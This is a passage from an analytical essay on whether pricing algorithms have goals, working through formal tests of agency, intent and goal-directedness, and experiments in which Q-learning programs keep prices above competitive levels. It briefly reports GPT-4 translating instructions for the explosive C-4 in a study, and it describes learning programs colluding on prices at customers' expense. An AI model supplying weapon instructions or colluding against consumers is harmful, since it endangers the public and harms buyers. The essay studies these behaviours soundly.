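The bank-hacking stories support the same conclusion. The user's blame dropped from 87 to 50 when she no longer asked for a crime. When the AI had its own goal as well as the choice of method, her blame was almost unchanged at 49. So the shop owner probably can't escape much blame by saying that her pricing program wanted high prices, but she might do better by showing that she never asked for them.

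A firm may gain more from claiming the opposite, that its program wants nothing. In their last study, Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a human had. Participants who saw less prejudice in the rater were less willing to hold the company liable. Under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose, the claim would not protect the company, because a court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care.

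Outrage at the company itself was harder to reduce. In another of their studies, participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm before they heard about any discrimination. After they heard about it, they were about as outraged at the company as at one whose human specialist had discriminated.

### How much the feeling of agency proves

People see wants in cardboard triangles and in the Nasdaq, so seeing them in a pricing program is weak evidence that they are there. How weak depends on how often the feeling also occurs when nothing has a goal. By Bayes' rule, the feeling multiplies the odds that a thing has goals by

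(chance of the feeling if it has goals) / (chance of the feeling if it has none)

Suppose people sense goals in 90 per cent of the things that have them. In a forest, they might also sense goals in 5 per cent of moving things that have none, such as leaves and falling stones. The feeling then multiplies the odds that a thing has goals by 18, so someone who started at even odds should become about 95 per cent confident. Among programs and price charts, people might sense goals in 60 per cent of the things that have none. The feeling then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should move from 50 to 60 per cent.

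These figures are invented, but they show why over-detection can't prove that pricing programs lack goals. A high rate of false alarms brings the ratio down towards 1, where the feeling is no evidence either way. It would be evidence against goals only if people got the feeling more often from things without goals than from things with them, and none of these experiments suggests that.

Defenders of machine goals can also point out that the same faculty is usually accurate about people and animals. Someone who concludes that a dog scratching at a door wants to go out is rarely mistaken, and nobody gives up such judgements just because a film of triangles can also prompt them. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about frogs, which shoot out their tongues at anything that zigzags like a fly. This habit gets frogs fed in a pond, even though it also makes them strike at abstract shapes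 on a laboratory display.

The reply holds only to the extent that the cues people use to recognize goals in animals also indicate goals in software. Some clearly don't. An upward line on a chart, for example, doesn't show whether the program behind it would act to keep the price up. Other cues may carry over better, such as a change of method to get the same result. People quickly notice when a dog that finds the door shut tries a window or fetches its owner. A language-model agent can behave in much the same way, but the shoe repricer can't.

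People also constantly have their guesses about what dogs want corrected. If someone thinks a dog wants to go out, she can open the door and see whether it goes. But an owner who decides that her pricing program is fighting for high prices may never see it in a situation that would prove her wrong.

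## Testing for goals by changing the situation

An owner who thinks her pricing program aims for high prices can check by changing something in the market and watching how the program responds. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention, and several groups in AI have based formal tests for goals on interventions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would pick a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopted this definition and called it "functional agency" because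 it concerns how a system behaves and leaves conscious experience aside.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

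0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. It will also learn to go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism node" for each of these three variables, describing how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually lies, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism,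 holds the others fixed, and looks for a response. Moving the cheese doesn't affect the ice, but it changes the mouse's decision rule, and that response marks the mouse's choice as a decision.

The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, the mouse will go the wrong way, and she can't infer from this what it wants. She has to keep the cheese in its new place over many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles.

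A further test separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. The mouse cares about its position, since it changes its rule when the ice changes. To find out why, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

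The same step could distinguish a pricing program that wants high prices from one that wants profit. Suppose an experimenter credits a learning program with a profit of 240 every period, whatever it charges. She then introduces a fault, so that customers see a price of 6 when the program enters 8, and vice versa. The program would learn to enter 6 if it wanted customers to see high prices, but would have no reason to change if it wanted only profit.

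### When customers stop paying 8

In the two-seller market, each seller earns 240 a period when both charge 8 and 200 when both charge 6. Suppose customers become more sensitive to price, and each seller's sales at 8 fall from 60 units to 40. Each unit still brings in 4 above its cost, so each seller now earns 160 at a price of 8, which is less than it would earn in a permanent price war at 6.

A copying program, which charges whatever its rival charged last period, will stay at 8 for as long as its rival does. If the rival changed its price, the program would too, but it would be following the same rule, and the test is for a change in the rule. A learned policy that engineers have frozen also stays at 8, because the entry in its table for "both at 8" has not changed. When the earnings of a program that is still learning drop to 160, it tries other prices and learns that undercutting is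 now more profitable, even with the price war that follows.

Kenton and colleagues say that frozen policies are generally not agents, because they don't adapt after training. The policy and its training process together do adapt, since retraining in the new market would produce a different policy.

Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. Levine describes what happens if someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still, and the thermostat never corrects this. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

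Whether the test finds an agent therefore depends on where the tester draws the boundary.

| Inside the boundary | Response when sales at 8 fall to 40 | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying program | Stays at 8 while its rival does | No |
| Copying program and an owner who checks the accounts | Stays at 8 until she replaces the program | Yes |
| Frozen learned policy | Stays at 8 | No |
| Frozen learned policy and a firm that retrains it | Stays at 8 until the firm retrains it | Yes |
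| Program that is still learning | Leaves 8 | Yes |

This supports the principal-attribution view for copying programs and frozen policies, because the firm does the adapting. The view has more difficulty with the program that is still learning, which would move away from 8 even if its owner never heard about the fall in demand, and with a language-model agent that lowers its price after reading a sales report. A follower of Searle can answer that adapting is not the same as wanting, because the man in the Chinese room could rewrite his own table by following rules. But someone who says this can't also cite a frozen program's failure to adapt as evidence that it wants nothing.

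An engineer can also treat parts of a program as separate agents. Many learning programs have a critic, which estimates what each action will earn, and an actor, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues model the critic as aiming only at accurate estimates and the actor as aiming only at a high rating. They say an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. When they model the whole program as one agent, it does have an incentive to do so. So even if a firm showed that no single part of its pricing program pursues profit, the program as a whole still could.

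The test can also reveal an influence that the objective function seems to rule out. Researchers had worried that recommender systems might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from data on past users. If people's opinions began to respond differently to what they saw, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. The system would still be adapting to how it changes people's opinions. The same could happen on an advertising platform that trains its click predictions on people who have already seen its ads.

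Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, each agent must always choose its best policy and never switch policies without a reason, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. In an example with a human and a robot assistant who want the same thing, it attributes all their decisions to one agent. It would presumably do the same with an owner and a learning program that both pursue the shop's profit, which may be the most common case, so it couldn't determine which of them wants it.

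### Whether the seller held its price to keep the rival's price up

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intent, the purpose behind a particular act. An agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

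Suppose that a seller looks four periods ahead, values them all equally, and considers only two policies. It can hold its price at 8, or it can undercut by charging 7 whenever its rival charges 8 and matching the rival otherwise. (A seller who knew that the market would close after four periods could do better by waiting and undercutting in the last one, but this seller doesn't consider that.)

| Policy | Rival drops to 6 after a cut | Rival certain to stay at 8 |
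|---|---|---|
| Hold 8 | 4 × 240 = 960 | 4 × 240 = 960 |
| Undercut | 330 + 3 × 200 = 930 | 4 × 330 = 1,320 |

Holding earns 30 more than undercutting if the rival responds to a cut, but 360 less if the rival is certain to stay at 8. Keeping the rival's price high was therefore the seller's reason for holding, and by this test the seller intended it. The seller may not have wanted a high price for its own sake, but Ward and colleagues also count the steps towards a goal as intended. A robot fetching coffee, for example, intends to get the beans.

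High prices also hurt the wholesaler, who sells 120 units a period to the two sellers instead of 200. But if the wholesaler were certain to lose this business anyway, the seller would still earn more by holding its price (960) than by undercutting (930), so it didn't intend the loss. Knowing that the loss was coming doesn't count as intent under this test, which makes the test narrower than the legal rule about substantially certain consequences.

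The full definition requires that the guarantee contain nothing unnecessary. Otherwise someone could guarantee both the rival's high price and the wholesaler's loss, see that undercutting became more attractive, and conclude that the seller intended both. By the same rule, a guarantee that covers all three later periods is too long. If the rival is certain to charge 8 in just one of them, undercutting earns 330 twice and 200 twice, for a total of 1,060, which is already more than 960. So the seller intends the rival's high price in each later period individually.

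An outcome that the seller can't affect doesn't count as intended either. If the rival's software has crashed and left its price stuck at 8, the seller may benefit from that high price but doesn't intend it.

The seller's beliefs also matter. Suppose a program has wrongly learned that a cut to 7 earns only 230 a period. It will hold its price at 8, but a guarantee about the rival wouldn't make undercutting look better, because four periods at 230 come to 920. This program charges the same price as the seller in the table but doesn't have the same intent.

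Beliefs are hard to read out of a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The tester brings about the outcome in question and sees whether the system changes what it does. For a pricing program, she would fix the rival's price at 8 and watch for undercutting. Ward and colleagues prove that both versions give the same answer for a system that finds the best policy after every intervention and changes its policy only if it gains by doing so. A copying program would stay at 8, and so would a frozen policy that had been trained to avoid a price war, so the behavioural version finds no intent in either. The frozen policy would learn to undercut if the firm retrained it against the fixed rival.

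Ward and colleagues apply this version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in many different places changed course.

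They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In their prompt, a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

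Another case was less clear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The same problem could arise if an investigator told a pricing agent that its rival would keep its price at 8 whatever happened. The agent might behave differently because the message sounded like part of a collusion inquiry.

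### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, they measure how much better a goal predicts what a system does than random guessing would.

To make predictions from a goal, they use a model that picks each option *a* in situation *s* with a probability π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) proportional to e<sup>β*U*(*a*, *s*)</sup>. Here *U* is how much the option contributes to the goal, and β is how reliably the model picks better options. At β = 0 the model guesses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

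MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*)] − ln(1/*n*)

where E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the terms for each choice add up.

Suppose that a program can charge only 6 or 8 and that its rival always matches it. At the original level of demand, 8 earns 240 and 6 earns 200. If the program always charges 8, a model with a very large β predicts this with near certainty, so the first term is ln 1, or 0. The score is then ln 2, about 0.69, which is the highest possible for a choice between two options. If the program charges 8 in only 75 per cent of periods, the best model also gives 8 a probability of 0.75, and the score is

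0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2 ≈ 0.13

A program that picks the better price three-quarters of the time gets less than a fifth of the maximum score, and one that picks it half the time gets zero. Measuring profit in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to the units.

A low score does not show whether a program cares little about profit or pursues it with poor information. A high score can also mislead, because a price of 8 that an owner set and forgot scores 0.69 for profit as long as 8 happens to be the better price. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score holds only for the conditions in which it was measured and suggest that measuring across interventions might solve the problem.

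In the two-seller market, it does. Suppose demand is at its original level in half the periods and weaker in the other half, when a price of 8 earns only 160. The forgotten price is now right half the time, so no value of β predicts it better than a coin toss, and it scores zero. A program that charges 8 when demand is strong and 6 when it is weak still scores 0.69.

Testing the forgotten price only when demand is weak would not reveal the problem. The price would be wrong in every period and still score 0.69, because MEG gives a system that always picks the worst option the same score as one that always picks the best. MacDermott and colleagues reason that neither pattern is likely to happen by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

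The tester also has to choose a suitable goal to measure. Every program without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a program that always charges 8 gets the maximum score for the goal of charging 8. The claim that a program wants high prices is informative only if it is about something beyond the program's own output, such as the rival's price.

Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In an experiment on a small grid by MacDermott and colleagues, the best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when any of four squares would do. By the same reasoning, a program's profits are little evidence that it is trying to make money if almost any price in its market is profitable.

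An earlier measure, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compares two ways of describing a system. As a "device", it follows a rule that takes inputs to outputs. As an "agent", it pursues a goal, perhaps with some mistakes. If *G* is the probability that the goal descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device descriptions give to it, then someone who starts with even odds should believe that the system is an agent with probability

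*G* / (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

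This measure and Kenton and colleagues' test can disagree about frozen policies. Orseau and colleagues mention a network inside the Go-playing program AlphaGo that could play well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A large frozen pricing network might count as an agent for the same reason, even though it would keep charging 8 after demand fell.

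Kenton and colleagues object that the measure considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also think it works badly when a system has only a few options, because a rule for choosing between 6 and 8 is already so short that adding a goal can't make it shorter. This would be a serious problem for simple pricing programs. For a large network in a stable market, the shorter description may still be the better way to predict next week's prices.

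### What behaviour leaves open

An investigator could know exactly what a program would do in every situation and still be unable to prove what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides behaviour into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into actions, with any biases and mistakes. It shows that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. For example, a program that always charges the most profitable price may want to make money and be good at it, or it may want to lose money and get every decision exactly wrong.

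Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is barely more complicated than the first, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some of the simplest descriptions are also uninformative, such as one in which the program wants nothing and just follows its policy. Watching the program in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because the same incompetent planning can explain whatever it does there.

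They conclude that observers need assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, such as how rational the system is. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. The problem is also less severe for software than for people. Engineers who wrote a learning algorithm know that it moves towards actions that have brought higher rewards, so they don't have to guess whether it is trying to lose money. A competition authority that has only a record of prices has to assume that the algorithm isn't trying to lose money, but few people would object to that assumption.

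Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs about the world. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about systems that do well under a wide range of interventions. If we know such a system's goals, we can work out its beliefs about how the world works from the points at which it switches between actions.

Suppose that sales at 8 fall gradually from 60 units and that the rival matches every price. At 50 units, both prices earn 200, so a program that wants profit and has accurate beliefs will then switch to 6. But the program keeps charging 8 until sales reach 45, when that price earns only 180. If we know that the program wants only profit, we can infer that it expects to sell 90 units at 6 instead of 100, because then 6 would also earn 180. If we don't know what it wants, it might correctly expect to sell 100 and be willing to give up 20 a period to keep the price high.

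Another intervention can distinguish these two explanations. If the wholesale price rises from 4 to 5, each sale earns a profit of 3 at a price of 8 and 1 at a price of 6. The program with the mistaken estimate will now switch to 6 when sales at 8 fall to 30, while the program that prefers high prices won't switch until they fall to about 27. Experiments like this can rule out particular combinations of goal and belief, but Levine notes that many others will always fit unless we make further assumptions. Richens and Everitt's theorem also assumes that the system's decision doesn't change its surroundings, but a seller's price can change what its rival does next.

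In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think scores such as MEG measure only how well a formal model fits a system. For example, if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for it can't do better than one wandering about. Similarly, when sales at 8 are exactly 50, both prices earn 200, and nobody can tell from a program's choice whether it is pursuing profit. A tester can solve this problem by changing demand until one price earns more.

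Identifying the exact goal is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A pricing agent might want profit, profit this quarter, or profit without lying to customers. For any two of these goals, a tester could set up a situation where they would lead to different behavior. But she could keep adding conditions forever, so she has to decide which differences matter. The owner of the shop with the leaking shoes would care a great deal about whether the agent's goal rules out lying.

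Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice after the same cheese. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, so a causal diagram of their decisions contains a loop. Game theory can handle this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the analyst must first assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing. With two pricing programs, an investigator may be trying to find out which of these they are doing.

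She could replace one of the programs with a simple script that charges 8 and drops to 6 after the other program cuts its price. The market would then have known rules, and the tests would be easy to apply. But the result might not hold when the remaining program competed against one that also learns.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency depends on four choices by the person making it: where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. For example, the copying program adapts if any change of price counts as adapting, but not if only a change of rule does. Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of their test depend on which variables the tester includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that the same causal structure can pass or fail that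 test, depending on whether the tester labels some variables as mechanisms.

People often have good reasons for making these choices one way rather than another, though Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but police have good reason to measure it relative to the road. For pricing programs, the best boundary depends on what someone needs to predict. An economist who wants to know whether a high price will last through a year of weak demand should count the firm as part of the system, because the firm will notice its losses and retrain the program. Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's price should look at the program alone. If the firm retrains it once a month, the program may keep charging 8 for weeks after that price has stopped being profitable. During those weeks, the price results from old training and no longer serves anyone's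 wish for profit.

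## Do pricing and trading algorithms pursue high prices or reach them by accident?

When two competing shops each use a learning program to set prices and tell it to earn as much as it can, both prices sometimes settle well above the competitive level, although nobody told the programs to keep prices high. The programs may have learned that undercutting starts a price war, in which case it makes some sense to say that they want high prices, at least as a means to profit. Or they may have stopped trying lower prices before finding out what those prices would earn, in which case the high prices are a mistake and are profitable only by accident.

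Economists have studied this question mostly with one simple kind of program, the Q-learner. Researchers like it because they can read every number the program stores and work out what it would do after any pair of prices. However, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

### How a Q-learner chooses a price

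As in Butlin's example, a Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. In these experiments, the situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period, and the estimates form a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price.

In each period the program finds the row for last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but with probability ε it picks a price at random, to learn about prices it would otherwise ignore. It then collects its profit π, sees what the rival charged, and so knows the new situation *s*′. Finally, it changes the one estimate it has just used:

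new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

This is the same correction as in that example, written with π for the reward and δ for the discount. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, supply figures for a market with only two prices, a competitive price of 1.47 and a high price of 1.93. Each seller earns 0.3375 a period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.3679 and the other 0.1180. With δ = 0.95 and a rival that picks at random, the high price is worth 4.555 and the low price 5.908, and the program starts with these estimates in every situation. Now suppose that both programs charged the high price last period and, by chance, do so again. With α = 0.15, the new estimate for the high price is

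0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) ≈ 4.764

This is still far below 5.908, so the program will go back to the low price unless it experiments again. If nothing else in the table changed, the high price would need 22 such updates to overtake the low one. Both programs would have to charge the high price at the same time, because a program that charges it alone earns only 0.1180, and no number of those updates would be enough.

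### The forced undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave two Q-learners the same market with 15 prices instead of two. The prices ranged from just below the competitive price to just above the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit. Each program's table had 3,375 estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had designed or instructed them to collude. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and rate of experimentation.

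A session ended when neither program's top-ranked price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted from about 400,000 periods to several million. In a typical setting, a session lasted 850,000 periods, or about eight years at five minutes per period, but the programs began raising prices much earlier.

Calvano and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible gain from collusion:

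(profit reached − competitive profit) / (profit under perfect collusion − competitive profit)

The average share was between 70 and 90 per cent across the settings. In the most closely studied setting it was 85 per cent, so each seller earned about 0.32 a period. The share was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

High profits alone don't show that a program has a strategy for keeping prices high. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory restricted output, and so kept prices up, even more than programs with memory did. A program without memory can't punish a rival for its past actions, so its high prices may only reflect a failure to learn.

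After training, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period, at whichever price would earn it the most in that period, and then let both programs follow their tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained.

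This response is much better evidence of a strategy than high prices alone, because a price that had simply been forgotten would not have changed. Parts of the response also look like anticipation. The program that had been forced to undercut its rival often kept its price low in the next period, even though the rival had not yet retaliated when the program chose that price. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be odd if the system were merely returning to its earlier prices.

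The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion could not be profitable. When the experimenters reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profit hardly counted, the share of the gain fell to 16 per cent. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would predict this by assuming that the programs want profit and believe rivals retaliate, but not by assuming that they want high prices as such.

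In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave Q-learning programs information about whether demand was strong or weak. Programs that gave heavy weight to future profits charged the same high price in both conditions, and Ye found that collusive strategies supported it. A record of these prices would look the same if an owner had set one high price and never changed it.

### What the "punishment" responds to

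Den Boer and colleagues object that programs without a collusive scheme can produce the same dip and recovery. In their example, program A charges the low price only if last period it charged the low price and its rival the high one. Program B charges the low price only if last period it charged the high price and its rival the low one. Both start at the high price. If a tester forces A to undercut once, both programs charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. A earns 0.3679 when it undercuts and 0.2229 in the next period, which is less in total than earning the high-price profit of 0.3375 twice.

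If B kept undercutting, A would go on charging the high price, and B would earn 0.3679 every period. Nothing deters B from doing this, so the high price lasts only because B's table happens not to keep undercutting. The pattern only looks like punishment of A followed by reconciliation.

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with two prices. Only about 43 per cent ended with a pair of strategies that punished undercutting and were each the best reply to the other, but both programs charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so many of the high prices had some other cause. Calvano's market has 15 prices, which allow too many strategies to list, so they don't claim that the same proportion holds there.

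*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that price rises, as well as price cuts, set off price wars between pricing programs. A shopkeeper who wanted high prices would presumably welcome a rival's price rise. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing rises can be part of an equilibrium, since it makes any departure from the usual price costly. But they also found that programs can settle on outcomes worse for both sellers than the competitive one and penalize departures from those, so the penalties maintain the usual price whether or not it is high.

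Deep-learning programs, which use neural networks instead of a table, may behave more as the theory of collusion predicts. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), colluding sellers should punish price cuts but follow price increases, and the paper reports programs whose behaviour is consistent with this.

The most thorough check on Q-learners is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano's market, switched learning off, and changed one thing at a time.

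| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One program undercuts for a period | The rival cuts its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices recover in 98 per cent of pairs |
| One program raises its price for a period | The rival cuts its price in 960 pairs |
| Each program gets a partner from another training run | The average price falls from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and the monopoly price |
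| The rival is a script that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then a low price forever | 77 per cent of programs undercut it within four periods |

Two frozen tables and last period's prices completely determine what happens next. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so those pairs would recover from anything a tester did. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 per cent of their sessions but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared their pairs with tables of random numbers, which also returned to the original prices in 70 per cent of trials, although they took an average of 14 periods instead of five.

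Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a single undercut rarely pays, since it was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs of programs. But a seller that knew its rival's table could plan a sequence of prices that took every response into account, and the best such plan would earn an average of 17.5 per cent more than the program's own policy. In all but one pair, at least one program could gain this way. When they trained five further pairs until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent. They also wrote punishing rules by hand that fitted into the table, which shows that it is large enough for effective punishment.

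These results count against saying that a Q-learner holds its price at 8 in order to keep its rival's price up. They count less against the claim that it wants profit. On Stalnaker's formula, a system can want something and go about it badly because its beliefs are false. These programs have poor estimates for prices they rarely tried, so ignorance could explain the missed 17.5 per cent. A program that is still learning would correct some of these estimates if it experimented more.

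The third row of the table suggests that the disposition to restore high prices may instead belong to the pair, since neither program keeps it when matched with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call it a convention that the pair keeps. A dispositionalist could say that the two programs together want a high price, much as List and Pettit say that a company can want something its directors don't. But a marble in a bowl also returns to one point from anywhere, and random tables often return to one price. The pair would be a better candidate for having wants if it also found a new profitable price when costs changed, which frozen tables can't do.

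### High prices without threats

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, traced high prices to what a program learns from each sale. The Q-learner above uses asynchronous learning, which updates its estimate only for the price it charged. With synchronous learning, the program also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's price that period, and updates its estimates for all of them. They found that programs designed to maximize only immediate profit reached high prices with asynchronous learning and competitive prices with synchronous learning.

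The two-seller market where each unit costs 4 illustrates the difference. Suppose a program that ignores future profits once charged 7 while its rival charged 6, and earned 150 by selling 50 units. Both sellers now charge 8 and earn 240 each. With asynchronous learning, the program still values 7 at 150, so it stays at 8. With synchronous learning, it calculates that 7 would have earned 330 against the rival's current price of 8, and it soon undercuts. The asynchronous program's high price results from an outdated estimate, not from a fear of retaliation, since the program doesn't look ahead.

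That calculation requires information about how many customers would have bought at a price the program didn't charge. A firm that lacks this information may have to use asynchronous learning, so high prices could still arise this way in practice.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that the important difference is how programs experiment. Some start with estimates that are far too high, try each price until it earns less than estimated, and then stop experimenting. This search could easily leave 7 with its old value of 150, whereas a program that experiments at random would try 7 again and discover the 330. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous programs which experiment at random do learn genuine collusion. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learners show no collusion when they keep experimenting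 at random often enough.

A program can also return to high prices without trying to influence anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes programs that become coupled through their shared experience. Suppose two programs choose between prices of 6 and 8, have no memory of past prices, and have mostly charged 8 at the same time, so each estimates the value of charging 8 at about 240. An experiment disturbs them and both end up at 6, where their estimates for 6 settle at 200. Neither updates its estimate for 8 while charging 6, so the estimate for 8 becomes the higher one in both programs at about the same time, and they return to 8 together.

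Neither program can respond to the other's price, because neither takes it as an input. Each moves to whichever price has the higher estimate, which is at most a crude way of pursuing profit. An onlooker would still see a price cut, a period of low prices and a return to high ones, as after a punishment. Synchronous learning breaks the coupling, because during the low-price period each program would keep calculating that 8 earns little against a rival at 6.

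The coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe depends on a particular history of experiments. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can, with positive probability, lock in high prices permanently, even with strategies that contain no punishment. A test for punishment would therefore miss some high prices that customers pay indefinitely. Its result would still be correct about the programs' goals, because a program that would ignore an undercut isn't trying to prevent one.

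### Whether owners would choose such programs

Den Boer and colleagues also point out that a firm gains little from collusion that takes so long to learn. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, all profit after period 165 makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total the program is supposed to maximize. The programs in Calvano's experiment took at least 400,000 periods to finish learning. If the objective function expresses what the owner wants, the high prices come too late to be worth much to her.

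An owner who cares about the distant future might choose a program other than Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that sets the probability of choosing each price based on what that price has earned. They scored total discounted profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 is the monopoly level. With very patient owners (discount factor δ = 0.9999), two Q-learners scored 49 each. When one owner switched to Exp3, her score rose to 62 and the other owner's fell to 26.

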